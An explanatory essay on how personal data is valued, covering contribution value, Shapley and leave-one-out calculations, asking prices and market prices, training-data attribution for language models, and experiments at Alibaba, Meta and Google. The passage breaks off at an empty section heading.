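# What personal data is worth: its contribution to an algorithm and its market price

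## Three numbers that are all called the value of data

Personal data is information about identifiable people, such as what they buy, where they go and whom they write to. Most of it is a by-product of ordinary activity, and companies keep it because it improves their forecasts. A retailer can use last month's receipts to better predict what to stock, and an advertiser can use browsing records to find the people most likely to click. Economists, computer scientists and lawyers have all tried to work out what such data is worth, but their answers often differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

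Consider a free shopping app with a million users. The company behind it keeps a record of everything each user looks at and buys, and it trains a recommendation system on those records. From a million shopping histories the system extracts patterns in what people buy together, so that a shopper who opens the page for a tent sees a sleeping mat next to it. Shops pay the company a commission on sales that come through the app. One of the users is a woman named Ana. What is her shopping history worth? (The app is imaginary, and so are its sums of money, but many real companies work in much this way.)

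### What the history adds

Suppose the shops pay $12 million a year in commissions, and would pay only $8 million if the app showed everybody the same list of bestsellers. The million histories together then have a contribution value of $4 million a year. The contribution value of a set of data is the gain it produces in an algorithm's output, or in the profit or welfare that depends on that output. If *v*(*D*) is the result the company gets from training on data *D*, the contribution of a further set *S* is *v*(*D* ∪ *S*) − *v*(*D*). The gain goes, at least initially, to whoever runs the algorithm.

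An equal share of the $4 million is $4 per user. But if the company deleted Ana's history alone and retrained the system, it would lose far less than $4, because thousands of other people have bought tents and mats. Say it would lose 10 cents. That is her marginal contribution, the change in value when one person's data joins the data already there. Both figures are correct. The company loses 10 cents if Ana withdraws her history and $4 per head if everybody does. (The Shapley value, which averages a person's marginal contribution over every order in which the data could have arrived, is one way to divide the whole $4 million among the users.)

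The contribution of data also depends on how it is used. Ai, Lyu and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *An Instrumental Value for Data Production and its Application to Data Pricing*. A buyer wants to forecast the sum of two unknown quantities and starts with a forecast whose variance, the expected squared error, is 2. The seller has two records. The average of the records measures the sum and cuts the variance to 2/17. The difference between the records leaves the variance at 2, because it only gives information about how far apart the two quantities are. A buyer making a different forecast might want that information. The contribution also depends on what the buyer already has. For example, an archive of the *New York Times* adds less to a question-answering system that already has the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. A figure for contribution value is therefore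 incomplete on its own. Ghorbani (2019) points out in *What is your data worth?* that the value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training data.

The company might also use Ana's history to choose offers for Ana herself. Other people's records are a poorer substitute for hers in that case, so deleting hers would cost the company more than 10 cents. The Economist's *Rethinking how we value data* summarizes a similar distinction from a report led by the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle. A patient's medical records may be most valuable when combined with everyone else's, while a browsing history is useful by itself to an advertiser targeting one person.

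### What Ana would want for it

Ana dislikes the thought of a stranger reading through her pharmacy purchases, and she would not hand over her history for less than $50 a year. That is her asking price, which economists call willingness to accept. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) defines it as the lowest price at which a person would part with a protection she already has, and distinguishes it from willingness to pay, the most she would give for a protection she lacks. People face the second choice when they browse through Tor, software that hides their activity but slows downloads. Ana might pay $5 a year for a version of the app that kept no history. Both amounts concern the same history, but she already has her privacy in the first case and has to buy it in the second.

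The $50 depends on how much Ana minds sharing her purchase history and on her bargaining position, not on how well the recommendation system works. If the company already had a copy of her purchases from her bank, refusing would protect very little, and she might accept a few dollars. The figure is also partly guesswork. Cofone (2026) argues in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* that people making these choices usually lack the facts they need, such as who else will receive the information and what harm could follow.

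### What somebody pays

The market price is what a buyer pays for data in a trade. A trade can happen only if the buyer is willing to pay at least the lowest amount the seller would accept. Ana's history would bring the company 10 cents and she wants $50 for it, so they would never trade in a cash market.

Yet the company has Ana's history, which it got by barter. It offers its app only to people who let it record their shopping. The app is worth $60 a year to Ana, more than the $50 she would ask for her history, so she signs up. No money changes hands, so a statistician looking for the price of her data would find zero, even though her asking price is $50. Her signing up shows only that she would rather have the app than keep her history to herself, which would be true whether she valued the history at $50 or at nothing.

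Most personal data changes hands this way. *Valuing Data as an Asset* (Veldkamp, 2023) describes search engines, social networks and many phone apps as barter, in which customers provide data instead of money. The audience-measurement company Nielsen, however, pays consumers money for access to their browsing and purchasing records, which *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) contrasts with the free services of Facebook and Google. Some exchanges mix the two. In Veldkamp's example, the grocery chain Whole Foods takes 5 to 10 percent off some products for customers who scan a code linking the purchase to their Amazon account.

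When personal data does have a cash price, the price may come from a later trade that doesn't involve the person. Suppose a data broker pays the app company 50 cents for a copy of each history. That is a market price for Ana's data, but Ana gets none of the money. The sale also raises the company's total revenue from her history to 60 cents, which is still far less than $50. Similarly, Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year to license posts that Reddit's users wrote, and *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) lists those users among the many creators who receive nothing from such deals.

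| Yearly sums in the imaginary app | Ana's history | All million histories, if every user is like Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution value to the recommendation system | $0.10 | $4 million |
| Market price, user to company | no cash; use of the app | no cash; use of the app |
| Market price, company to broker | $0.50 | $500,000 |
| Asking price | $50 | $50 million |
| Willingness to pay | $5 | $5 million |

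Even prices like the broker's are hard to find. Firms create most data for their own use and never sell it (Coyle and Manley, 2022, *What is the Value of Data?*), and established sellers such as credit bureaus generally do not post their prices. Some datasets trade openly on platforms such as Snowflake, but Veldkamp (2025) warns in *The Hidden Price of Data* against generalising from them, because firms keep the most economically important data.

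The vocabulary makes comparison harder than it should be. Raskar, Vepakomma and colleagues (2019), in *Data Markets to support AI for All*, call the relevance and uniqueness of a dataset its "intrinsic" value, and the part that comes from supply and demand "extrinsic". For Ai and colleagues usefulness for a task is "instrumental", and "intrinsic" means something else again, such as the worth of a newspaper as news. Parsons and Viljoen (2024), in *Valuing Social Data*, go back to an older pair of terms from political economy. A favourite coat has a use value to its wearer, in warmth and familiarity, and an exchange value, the price it would fetch. Someone can translate the first into the second, they argue, but the translation leaves things out. (Their own term, prediction value, is the use value of data in inferring and influencing what people do.)

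### Copies and lookalikes

After the broker's purchase, the company still has every history. Data is nonrival, which means that many people can use it at once without using it up. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, contrast it with a kilogram of rice or an hour of an accountant's time, which are gone once someone has used them. Their example is software that helps doctors diagnose skin cancer. If each hospital trains the software only on images from its own patients, every version is worse than it could be. All the hospitals could train on all the images without using them up.

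Nonrivalry complicates each of the numbers. Ana's history has a separate contribution value for each algorithm trained on it, and the price in any one sale is limited by what that buyer expects to gain. A seller can still keep a nonrival good scarce by encrypting it or signing an exclusive contract, and often has a motive to. If the app company sells to a rival shopping app, it keeps its own copy but may lose customers because the rival can then make better recommendations.

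Shopping histories also overlap. Anyone with the records of people who shop like Ana can make a fair guess at what she will buy and how much she would pay, without seeing her record. Bergemann and colleagues give a similar example with location data, where one driver's phone reveals the traffic to every driver nearby. What strangers decide to share affects Ana, which is called a data externality. In the model in *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022), this externality lowers the price of data.

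### People, groups and trained models

Because of this overlap, data about Ana is hard to separate from data about people like her. Many privacy laws protect "personal data" and define it narrowly. Parsons and Viljoen prefer the term "social data" because, they argue, companies nearly always collect records for what they reveal about people in general rather than about one person. For example, Ana's receipts helped to establish that people who buy tents in May buy sleeping mats within a week, but that is a fact about a group. Now suppose the company strips out the names and keeps only totals of this kind. Ana has much less to worry about, so her asking price might drop from $50 to almost nothing, even though the data might contribute almost as much to the recommendations as before.

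The trained system is distinct from the data used to train it. Jones and Tonetti class data as an input and the trained algorithm as a product. For example, driving software is produced from sensor readings and the recorded actions of expert drivers. Veldkamp adds an intermediate step, in which data managers turn raw data into structured data before analysts turn it into knowledge of what to do. In the app, the raw data is a log of taps and receipts, the structured data is a clean table of who bought what, and the trained system is a file of numerical parameters used to rank products. The company could delete the log and still earn money from the file. The file's sale price would not measure the contribution of the histories, because the file also embodies engineers' work and a good deal of computing. Isolating that contribution requires comparing commissions with and without the histories.

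### Where the choice of number matters

National statisticians count databases as part of a country's capital stock. Under the international rules that Coyle and Manley described in 2022, they value a database that a firm builds for its own use at what it cost to build, and one that it builds for sale at the market price. If the app company keeps its histories to itself and spends $300,000 a year on storage and data staff, statisticians add about $300,000 to investment in data and don't count the $4 million in extra commissions. The company's own balance sheet may show even less. According to Veldkamp, standard accounting rules would give a book value of zero to customer data that a firm collects through its sales.

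Taxes raise the same difficulty. A 10 percent tax on sales of data would bring in $50,000 from the broker's purchases. If the company stopped selling copies, the tax would bring in nothing, even though the recommendations would earn as much as before. A 10 percent tax on the contribution would bring in $400,000, but the tax authority would have to establish what the company would have earned without the histories, which is not recorded in any ledger.

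If a court ordered the company to pay users what their data is worth, Ana could argue for $50 and the company for 10 cents. The broker's 50 cents falls between those figures, but it measures neither her loss nor the company's gain. The amount would also depend on how many people made the claim together. A million users who threatened to withdraw their histories at once would put $4 million in commissions at risk, or $4 each, compared with 10 cents for Ana on her own.

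## How to compute what a dataset adds to an algorithm

Ana's shopping history came to 10 cents in one calculation and $4 in another. Both use the value function *v*, where *v*(*S*) is the algorithm's score after training on the data of a set of people *S*. The score might be the percentage of correct predictions on a test set (examples the company kept out of training) or the profit from the predictions. Analysts usually subtract the algorithm's score with no data, so that *v*(∅) = 0.

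A much smaller app might have three users, A, B and C, and be scored by the number of useful recommendations it makes in a day. A and B have almost the same tastes, so their histories are nearly identical, while C shops for other things.

| Data the app trains on | Useful recommendations, *v* |
|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 60 |
| C alone | 40 |
| A and B | 70 |
| A and C, or B and C | 100 |
| A, B and C | 110 |

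### Leaving one person out

Ana's 10 cents was a leave-one-out value, the drop in the score when the company deletes one person's data and retrains. If *N* is the set of all users, the leave-one-out value of user *i* is

LOO(*i*) = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* \ {*i*})

For A this is 110 − 100 = 10. B's value is also 10, and C's is 110 − 70 = 40. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) traces the method to work by the statistician Cook in 1977.

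The three values sum to 60, but the app makes 110 recommendations. The app could make the other 50 from either A's history or B's, so it keeps them if only one of the two leaves, and they count toward nobody's value. If A and B both delete their histories, the app loses 70 recommendations, although their two values sum to only 20.

### Averaging over every order

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley took up a more general version of this problem in 1951. Stanford HAI's *Quantifying the Value of Data* (2021) describes it as a team that earns a bonus by solving a problem together and wants to split the bonus fairly. Shapley's solution is to imagine the members arriving one at a time, note how much each arrival raises the total, and average each member's increases over every possible order of arrival (six orders for three users).

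| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 10 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 10 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 10 | 40 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 35 | 35 | 40 |

Whichever of A and B comes first gets credit for the 50 shared recommendations. Each comes first half the time, so each gets an average of 25 of them, plus the 10 that nobody else supplies. C overlaps with no one and gets 40 under either method. The Shapley values sum to 110.

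For *n* users, the general formula is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out user *i*, and |*S*| is the number of people in it. The second bracket is what *i* adds to *S*. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the people in *S* arrive before *i*.

The two methods suit different decisions. If A threatens to leave and B is staying, the company should pay no more than the worth of 10 recommendations to keep A's history. But if the three users own the app together and want to share its revenue, 10, 10 and 40 would leave almost half the money unclaimed, and 35, 35 and 40 would use it up. (California's privacy regulations allow businesses to use either a marginal or an average value.)

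Shapley's method is the only one that satisfies all four of these rules:

| Rule | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Null player | Data that never changes the score gets nothing | If *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) = *v*(*S*) for every *S*, then φ(*i*) = 0 |
| Symmetry | People whose data always adds the same amount get the same value | If *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) = *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) for every *S* without *i* and *j*, then φ(*i*) = φ(*j*) |
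| Linearity | The value for two tasks together is the sum of the values for each | φ(*i*) under *v* + *w* = φ(*i*) under *v* + φ(*i*) under *w* |
| Efficiency | The values sum to the whole result | Σ φ(*i*) = *v*(*N*) |

The efficiency rule is needed to determine the formula. Ghorbani and Zou list only the other three rules and state that these already determine it, apart from its scale, but leave-one-out satisfies those three as well. It fails only efficiency, which matters when there is a fixed sum to divide and much less when the question is how much worse the algorithm would perform if one contributor left.

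The Shapley value can also reward cheating. Suppose B's history were an exact copy of A's. The two together would be worth 60, and each would get 30. If B opened a second account with the same history, each of the three copies would get 20, and B would collect 40 without contributing anything new. *A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) lists such replication attacks among the problems of trading data, which costs almost nothing to copy, along with pricing methods meant to resist them.

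### Data Shapley

In 2019, Ghorbani and Zou at Stanford applied the idea to machine learning and called it Data Shapley. Each training example, or each person or hospital that supplies examples, is a member of the team, and the trained model's performance is the bonus.

An exact calculation needs a score for every possible subset of the data. Three users have eight subsets, counting the empty one, but a thousand patients have about 10³⁰¹. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the average from a sample. Their program shuffles the examples, adds them one at a time, retrains the model after each addition and records the change in performance. Once the model performs about as well as it would with all the data, the program stops and credits the remaining examples with zero for that round. Then it reshuffles and repeats until the averages settle.

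One test used training sets with deliberate mistakes, such as 3,000 emails of which 600 were mislabelled as spam or not spam. Checking the examples in order, starting with the lowest Shapley value, found the wrong labels early. Checking them by leave-one-out value worked reasonably well for one of three models, but was about as slow as searching at random for the other two. One likely reason is that removing a single example from thousands hardly changes the model, so chance variation can be larger than the effect of the removal.

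Another test used medical records from UK Biobank, a large British health database, to predict who would later develop breast or skin cancer. Each training set had 500 patients who developed the cancer and 500 who did not. Deleting patients from the highest-valued down made the predictions much worse, while deleting the lowest-valued ones improved them. The researchers also used the values to train a second model that estimated a new patient's value from their characteristics, and used it to choose from a pool of 2,000 more patients. Adding those with the highest estimates improved the predictions faster than adding patients at random.

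Some records had negative value. When Ghorbani and Zou valued the data from 22 health centres for predicting colon cancer, the value of Nottingham's data was clearly negative. Age was the best single predictor of the disease across the country, but in the Nottingham data the diagnosed and healthy patients did not differ significantly in age. Ghorbani and Zou suggest this is why the data hurt the model. Nottingham's records could have been accurate and still made the model worse, because they showed a pattern that did not hold elsewhere.

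### How much people differ

In the studies that have checked, some people's data contributes more to an algorithm than other people's, so paying everyone equally would not be a reasonable shortcut. In *Valuating User Data in a Human-Centric Data Economy*, Paraschiv and Laoutaris (2019) estimated how much different users' film ratings helped a recommendation system, counting the recommendations that came close to a viewer's actual tastes. Some users' ratings were up to four times as valuable as others'. The most valuable ratings came from users who mainly rated popular films and gave them high marks. Ratings from users who gave high marks to obscure films were worth less, since the system's task was to predict ordinary taste.

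The differences were larger in taxi data. Andrés Azcoitia, Paraschiv and Laoutaris (2020), in *Computing the Relative Value of Spatio-Temporal Data*, forecast demand for taxis in Chicago from the ride records of the 15 largest companies, with all the smaller ones pooled as a sixteenth. With only 16 participants they could calculate exact Shapley values. For the city as a whole, pooling data was almost pointless, since each company could forecast demand with over 96 percent accuracy from its own rides. In 26 of the city's 77 districts, however, pooling improved accuracy by an average of at least 20 percent. These are the figures for four companies in one of those districts:

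| Company | Share of rides | Shapley value (points of accuracy) | Leave-one-out value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 37.9% | 16.4 | −1.2 |
| 14 | 34.0% | 16.7 | −0.9 |
| 13 | 18.1% | 17.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 11.2 | 0.5 |

Company 1 had about a fifteenth as many rides as company 6 but about two-thirds of its Shapley value, so paying per ride would favour the large companies. If payments were based on leave-one-out value, the two largest companies would owe money. The values also varied by district. Company 13 had the highest of the four in this district, at 17.9, but only 0.3 in another.

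Andrés Azcoitia and colleagues then estimated values for 4,968 individual drivers. The number of rides a driver reported explained only about 18 percent of the variation in value. Seven drivers picked at random were enough, on average, to reproduce the pattern of demand across the city with 95 percent accuracy. This makes the ranking of drivers harder to interpret, because the estimation method stops adding drivers when a group reaches 95 percent of full accuracy. A driver's score therefore mostly measures how useful the rides are in a very small group. Removing almost any one driver from a database of thousands would make no noticeable difference.

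Nielsen (2024), in *Whose Data, Whose Value?*, draws legal lessons from the cancer and taxi studies. If a small part of the data accounts for most of an algorithm's performance, regulators could ask companies to collect less without making their products much worse, and a small firm with well-chosen data might compete with a large one. Nielsen also warns that giving people property rights in their data would not spread the gains equally. These conclusions fit forecasting tasks like those in the two studies better than they fit large language models, since Nielsen concedes that more data may well always be better for such models.

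### Valuing data without retraining

Researchers can retrain a taxi-forecasting model thousands of times, although doing so is tedious. Retraining a large language model even a few dozen times would be prohibitively expensive, so they look for ways to estimate the value of data from a model they train only once.

One approach is the influence function, which statisticians developed decades ago. It estimates how much a model's output would change if one training example counted for slightly more or slightly less, which is how *Concept Influence* (2026) defines an influence score. The calculation uses gradients. The gradient of an example shows how to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, to change the error on that example as quickly as possible. If *g* is the gradient for a training example, *h* the gradient for a test example and *H* a matrix describing how sharply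 the training error curves around the finished model, then giving the training example slightly more weight reduces the test error roughly in proportion to

*h* · *H*⁻¹*g*

The number is positive if learning from the training example also helps with the test example, and negative if it hurts. Since this approximates leave-one-out, it has the same flaw of making near-duplicates such as A and B both look dispensable.

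For a large model, *H* is too big to compute exactly, and the gradients take up an enormous amount of storage. Researchers compress both and lose some accuracy. *LoRIF* (2026) applies the method to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, the data used to adapt a model after its main training. After one pass to build an index, researchers can repeatedly look up which examples mattered without recomputing their gradients. Checking such scores still takes a lot of computing, because the only direct test is to remove the data and retrain. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, this check took about 5,700 hours of processor time, or about eight months on a single graphics processor.

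Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, found a way to estimate Shapley values while the model trains. A neural network learns in many small steps, and in each one the program adjusts the parameters using a batch of examples. Because a step is small, its effect on the test error is close to a straight line, and on a straight line each example's effect simply adds to the others'. The Shapley value of an example for one step is then approximately

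η × (*h* · *g*)

where η is the size of the step and *g* and *h* are the gradients at that moment. Adding up the steps in which the example appears gives its value for the whole run. A more precise version includes a term for interactions between examples in the same batch, which lowers the value of an example that has many near-copies there.

Wang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model that is tiny by current standards. The simple version estimated the effect of each step with a relative error generally under 10 percent and took barely longer than ordinary training. The more precise version had an error under 4 percent and took about twice as long as ordinary training. About 16 percent of the training passages had negative values, even though the dataset's curators had already filtered it several times. When the researchers removed those passages and trained again,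 the model needed about 25 percent fewer steps to reach the same performance. Removing the harmful passages they found with influence functions also helped, but slightly less.

The same experiment tested whether a passage could contribute to a text that does not copy it. The researchers took a Wikipedia passage about a band's new line-up and had GPT-4 write a story about a violinist who takes up jazz. The passage ranked about 20,900th out of 320,000 by the number of words it shared with the story, but about 142nd by Shapley value. Wang and colleagues argue that copyright owners should therefore receive some royalties even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. The ranking supports the claim that the passage contributed something, but it doesn't show how much, because a passage ranked 142nd could still account for a minute share of the total.

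These calculations assume that the model is trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each example pushes the parameters in proportion to its gradient. Developers of large models mostly use Adam, which rescales each push according to earlier gradients. Wang and colleagues treated SGD as an adequate stand-in for Adam, but Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dispute that in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*. They trained the same model on the same data with both methods, estimated Shapley values by retraining, and found a correlation of only 0.06 between the two sets of values. Some of that disagreement may be noise, since retraining can give highly unstable values. But the values from their version of the calculation, built for Adam, had a correlation above 0.99 with the measured changes in performance, and training ran at about 95 percent of its normal speed.

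An alternative that requires less computation uses only the data. *Geometric Data Valuation via Leverage Scores* (2025) treats each record as a point in space and values it by how much it adds to the variety of the dataset, based on whether it extends the set in a new direction. The drawback is that a space has a limited number of directions. The UK Biobank experiment described each patient with 285 characteristics. Once the dataset contained 285 sufficiently different patients, this method would give every further patient a value of zero, even though adding them might still improve the predictions.

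### From accuracy to money

These methods produce a dollar figure only if *v* is already in dollars. A company can measure the conversion to dollars by improving its algorithm and tracking its sales. Andrés Azcoitia and colleagues cite eBay's estimate that a 15 percent improvement in its recommendations raised revenue by 6 percent, or $540 million in 2016. If revenue rose in proportion to accuracy, the linearity rule would allow a simple conversion, and a group of users responsible for a tenth of the improvement would get credit for $54 million. That figure would be revenue before costs, and it would assume that the improvement came from data rather than better engineering. Field experiments that remove data from a working service can measure the effect on revenue more directly.

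Revenue often does not rise in proportion to accuracy. Suppose the three-user app sells its recommendations to a single client, who pays $100 a day if there are at least 100 useful ones and nothing otherwise. A and C together are worth $100, and so are B and C, but A and B are worth nothing. C's arrival completes the required group in four of the six orders, A's in one and B's in one, so the Shapley values are about $17 for A, $17 for B and $67 for C. C's value is now four times A's, though it was only slightly higher when measured in recommendations. An analyst who calculated the values in recommendations and then converted them to money would therefore underpay C.

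Others avoid the conversion by starting with a sum of money. Paraschiv and Laoutaris assume that a film service has already decided to return a share of its revenue to users, such as 5 or 10 percent, and use Shapley values only to divide it. Their method can therefore determine that one user should get four times as much as another, but it can't set the total, which competition or the law would have to settle.

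Data can also make money without improving a prediction. *The Value of Data Records* (Galperti, Levkun and Perego, 2022) studies a shopping platform that knows what each buyer would pay and decides how much of this to reveal to a seller. Suppose the platform has records on 100 people who would pay $1 for a product and 200 who would pay $2. With no information about individuals, the seller would charge everyone $2, because 200 sales at $2 bring in more than 300 sales at $1.

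Suppose the platform wants its shoppers to save money. It can put all the $1 shoppers in a group with 100 of the $2 shoppers, and tell the seller only which group each shopper is in. The seller earns $200 from the mixed group whether he charges $1 or $2. If he charges $1, the 100 $2 shoppers in the group save $1 each. The $1 shoppers save nothing, because they pay what the product is worth to them.

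But the $1 shoppers made the savings possible. One more of them would let the platform move another $2 shopper into the cheap group, while an extra $2 shopper would just pay full price. So each $1 record is worth $1 to the platform and each $2 record is worth nothing. In general, suppose the seller would charge everyone a price *p* without help from the platform. The record of a buyer willing to pay *w* is then worth *w* when *w* is below *p*, and *w* − *p* otherwise. For example, if *p* is $3, the records of buyers willing to pay $1, $2, $3 and $4 are worth $1, $2, $0 and $1.

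If a court ordered the platform to pay each user according to the savings on that user's own purchases, all the money would go to the wrong people. Galperti and colleagues suggest using the data values they calculate as a benchmark for checking such awards, but they leave open whether a court should follow them.

Their values are marginal, like leave-one-out values, but they sum to the total because doubling the number of every type of record in this model doubles the savings. If 100 records are worth $1 each, they account for the whole $100 of savings. The values of A and B did not sum to the total because their histories contained much of the same information. Galperti and colleagues deliberately exclude that kind of overlap by assuming that one buyer's record reveals nothing about another buyer. Their result shows that records can affect one another's value even without this overlap, but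 it can't be applied unchanged to a recommendation system that learns from similar people.

### Is the value intrinsic?

The Shapley value of a piece of data depends on what the algorithm is predicting. Zou told Stanford HAI that Data Shapley is "not meant to be an intrinsic value for a piece of data". In his example, blood sugar readings are worth more than blood pressure readings for predicting diabetes, but the order might well be reversed for heart disease.

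The calculations above support his claim, but a dataset's value depends on more than the task. A's history is worth 35 recommendations when B is a user and 60 when B is not. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, changing the training method from stochastic gradient descent to Adam almost completely reshuffled the values. The owner's aims matter too. If the shopping platform took a share of the seller's profits instead of trying to save shoppers money, it would reveal all its information, and the $2 records would become the more valuable ones.

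The value of a text also changes during training. Wang and colleagues tracked how much different sources helped GPT-2 predict a piece of mathematical writing. General web pages helped in the first few steps, when the model was presumably still learning basic English. Their value soon turned negative and then settled near zero, while scientific papers contributed the most.

*Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) describes a version of the Shapley value that averages a record's value over many datasets drawn from the same population, so the result doesn't depend on who happened to be in one sample. A hospital might use it to estimate what a certain kind of patient record is usually worth for predicting diabetes, but it would still have to choose the disease, the model and the population.

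These values can still help set payments, just as clubs can pay a goalkeeper whose worth to the team depends on the defenders. People who share data for one purpose could agree beforehand on a value function and divide the proceeds accordingly. Andrés Azcoitia and colleagues call the Shapley value a "necessary evil" for dividing proceeds, since the simpler measures they tried gave such different results. Zou also thinks it could become a basis for compensation, but his paper with Ghorbani does not propose paying people exactly their Shapley value, because the calculation leaves out privacy and what the data means to the person.

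However, the parties have to agree on the value function before they see the results. Otherwise, the company could choose one that makes its users' data look less valuable, and the users' lawyers could do the opposite. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) raises the same concern about estimation methods, since someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever one supports the claim they want to make. A payment scheme covering the whole economy would be even harder, because somebody would have to track each person's data through every company and task that used it.

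The values have worked well for finding data to throw away, such as the mislabelled emails and the 16 percent of passages that slowed GPT-2 down, but they can fail when a buyer wants the best small set. If C's history in the three-user app added only 20 recommendations instead of 40, the Shapley values would be 35 for A, 35 for B and 20 for C. A buyer who could afford only two histories and chose those with the highest values would get A and B, which together produce 70 recommendations, although A and C would produce 80.

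Leave-one-out gives the right answer here, ranking C first at 20 and A and B equal at 10. But a buyer who could afford only one history and followed that ranking would choose C's and get 20 recommendations instead of 60. Neither ranking accounts for what else the buyer will buy. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) notes that people increasingly treat Data Shapley as a standard tool for judging data quality, particularly in fields like healthcare. A hospital that used it to choose a few hundred patient records from a large archive could pay for many records that are useful but nearly identical.

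## What happens when the data is taken away

The most direct way for a company to find out what personal data contributes is to stop using it for some customers and compare them with the rest. This is leave-one-out on a larger scale, with the company removing a whole kind of data instead of one person's records and measuring the loss in sales or advertising revenue. The test requires control of a working service, so most of the evidence comes from large platforms and the researchers who work with them.

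### Alibaba's homepage

On an ordinary day in the summer of 2019, the Chinese shopping company Alibaba stopped using personal data to choose the products on some customers' homepages. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 555,800 customers. Half of them got their usual recommendations, according to a summary with the same title from USC Marshall, a business school (2023). For the other half, the algorithm could use facts about products and sellers but not the customer's demographics or past browsing, clicks and purchases.

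Without personal data, the algorithm recommended whatever was popular. The number of different products it showed fell from 4 million to about 280,000, according to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun teaches. Customers clicked on 1.1 percent of the recommendations instead of 4.5 percent, and spent 81 percent less through them. Small and medium-sized sellers lost 90 percent of their homepage sales, and leading sellers lost 79 percent.

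These losses are only for the homepage, and Alibaba's customers spend far more through the search bar, which worked as usual during the experiment. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, tracked what the same customers did there. Adding their figures for the two channels gives a much smaller loss:

| Average per customer that day | With personal data | Without it | Change |
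|---|---|---|---|
| Spending through the homepage | 1.36 | 0.26 | −81% |
| Spending through search | 9.11 | 9.69 | +6% |
| Spending through both | 10.47 | 9.95 | −5% |
| Orders through both | 0.128 | 0.117 | −9% |

Search made up for about 53 percent of the spending lost on the homepage. The remaining 5 percent drop in spending could be due to chance, because spending varies so much between customers, but the 9 percent drop in orders is much too large to be due to chance.

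Customers mostly searched for the kinds of products the homepage now showed less. When the homepage showed 91 percent fewer clothes, for example, customers looked at 9 percent more clothes in search. But they also looked at 26 percent more furniture in search after the homepage showed them four times as much of it. A recommendation system therefore creates some of the demand it appears to satisfy.

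### From one day's sales to a yearly sum

The average customer without personalized recommendations spent 1.106 less through the homepage and 0.584 more through search, a net decrease of 0.522. Converting that decrease into an amount per user per year requires several assumptions, and the round numbers here are only illustrative.

| Step | Assumption | Result per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Sales lost in a day | The amounts are in yuan, and nobody rescaled them to protect business secrets | 0.522 yuan |
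| Sales lost in a year | The customer visits the homepage on 200 days, all like the day of the experiment | 104 yuan |
| Revenue Alibaba loses | Alibaba earns 4 percent of sales in fees and advertising | 4.2 yuan |
| The same in dollars | A dollar is worth 7 yuan | $0.60 |

By this estimate, using personal data on the homepage brings in about 60 cents of revenue per customer per year. Leaving out the extra spending in search would raise the figure to $1.26, and assuming that spending fell by 9 percent, in line with orders, would raise it to $1.07. Counting sales instead of revenue would raise it much more, to about $15, but most of that goes to the sellers, who have to pay for the goods out of it.

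The 60 cents isn't comparable with Ana's 10 cents, which was the loss from training the system without her. In the Alibaba experiment, the company stopped using people's data to choose products for them. It could lose 60 cents on a single customer who opted out, even if millions of others stayed. But that customer's history would be of little use if Alibaba hadn't learned from the others what similar people tend to buy. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the 60 cents is due to the customer's own data and how much to everyone else's.

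### Ads without tracking

Many online shops install a few lines of code, called a pixel, that notify Meta when a visitor buys something. Meta calls this off-site data, because the purchase happens outside Facebook and Instagram. Meta's advertising system uses the purchases to learn what kind of person buys a product, and shows ads for it to similar people.

*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) tested how more than 70,000 advertisers would fare without data on purchases made outside Meta's site. For a small part of each campaign, Meta's system looked for people likely to click on the ad instead of people likely to buy, because Meta can observe clicks on its own site. The researchers also withheld the ads from some users at random so they could subtract the customers who would have bought the product anyway. The median cost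 of gaining an extra customer was $38.16 with the purchase data, and the median loss of effectiveness would raise it by 31 percent, to $49.93. At that higher cost, $1,000 of advertising would bring in about 20 extra customers instead of 26. Small advertisers lost more than large ones.

In slides from 2023, Wernerfelt and colleagues explain that their experiment changed the outcome the system was trying to predict but not the information it used, which still included off-site data. Losing that data altogether could therefore cost advertisers more than 31 percent, at least until Meta found other ways to target ads.

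A larger experiment measured what websites earn from ads without third-party cookies, the small files that let advertising companies recognize the same browser on different sites. Google planned to remove these cookies from its Chrome browser and replace them with Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools that reveal less about each person. In a test on about 60 million users, some kept their cookies, some lost them and some got the new tools instead. *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?* (Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi, 2025) examined 200 million ad views from the test on more than 5,000 publishers' sites. Publishers earned 29.1 percent less without cookies, and Privacy Sandbox recovered only 4.2 percent of the loss. The later journal version put the loss at about 35 percent worldwide and 66 percent in the European Union, according to Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?*. In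 April 2025, Google abandoned its plan to remove the cookies.

### Films, news and search

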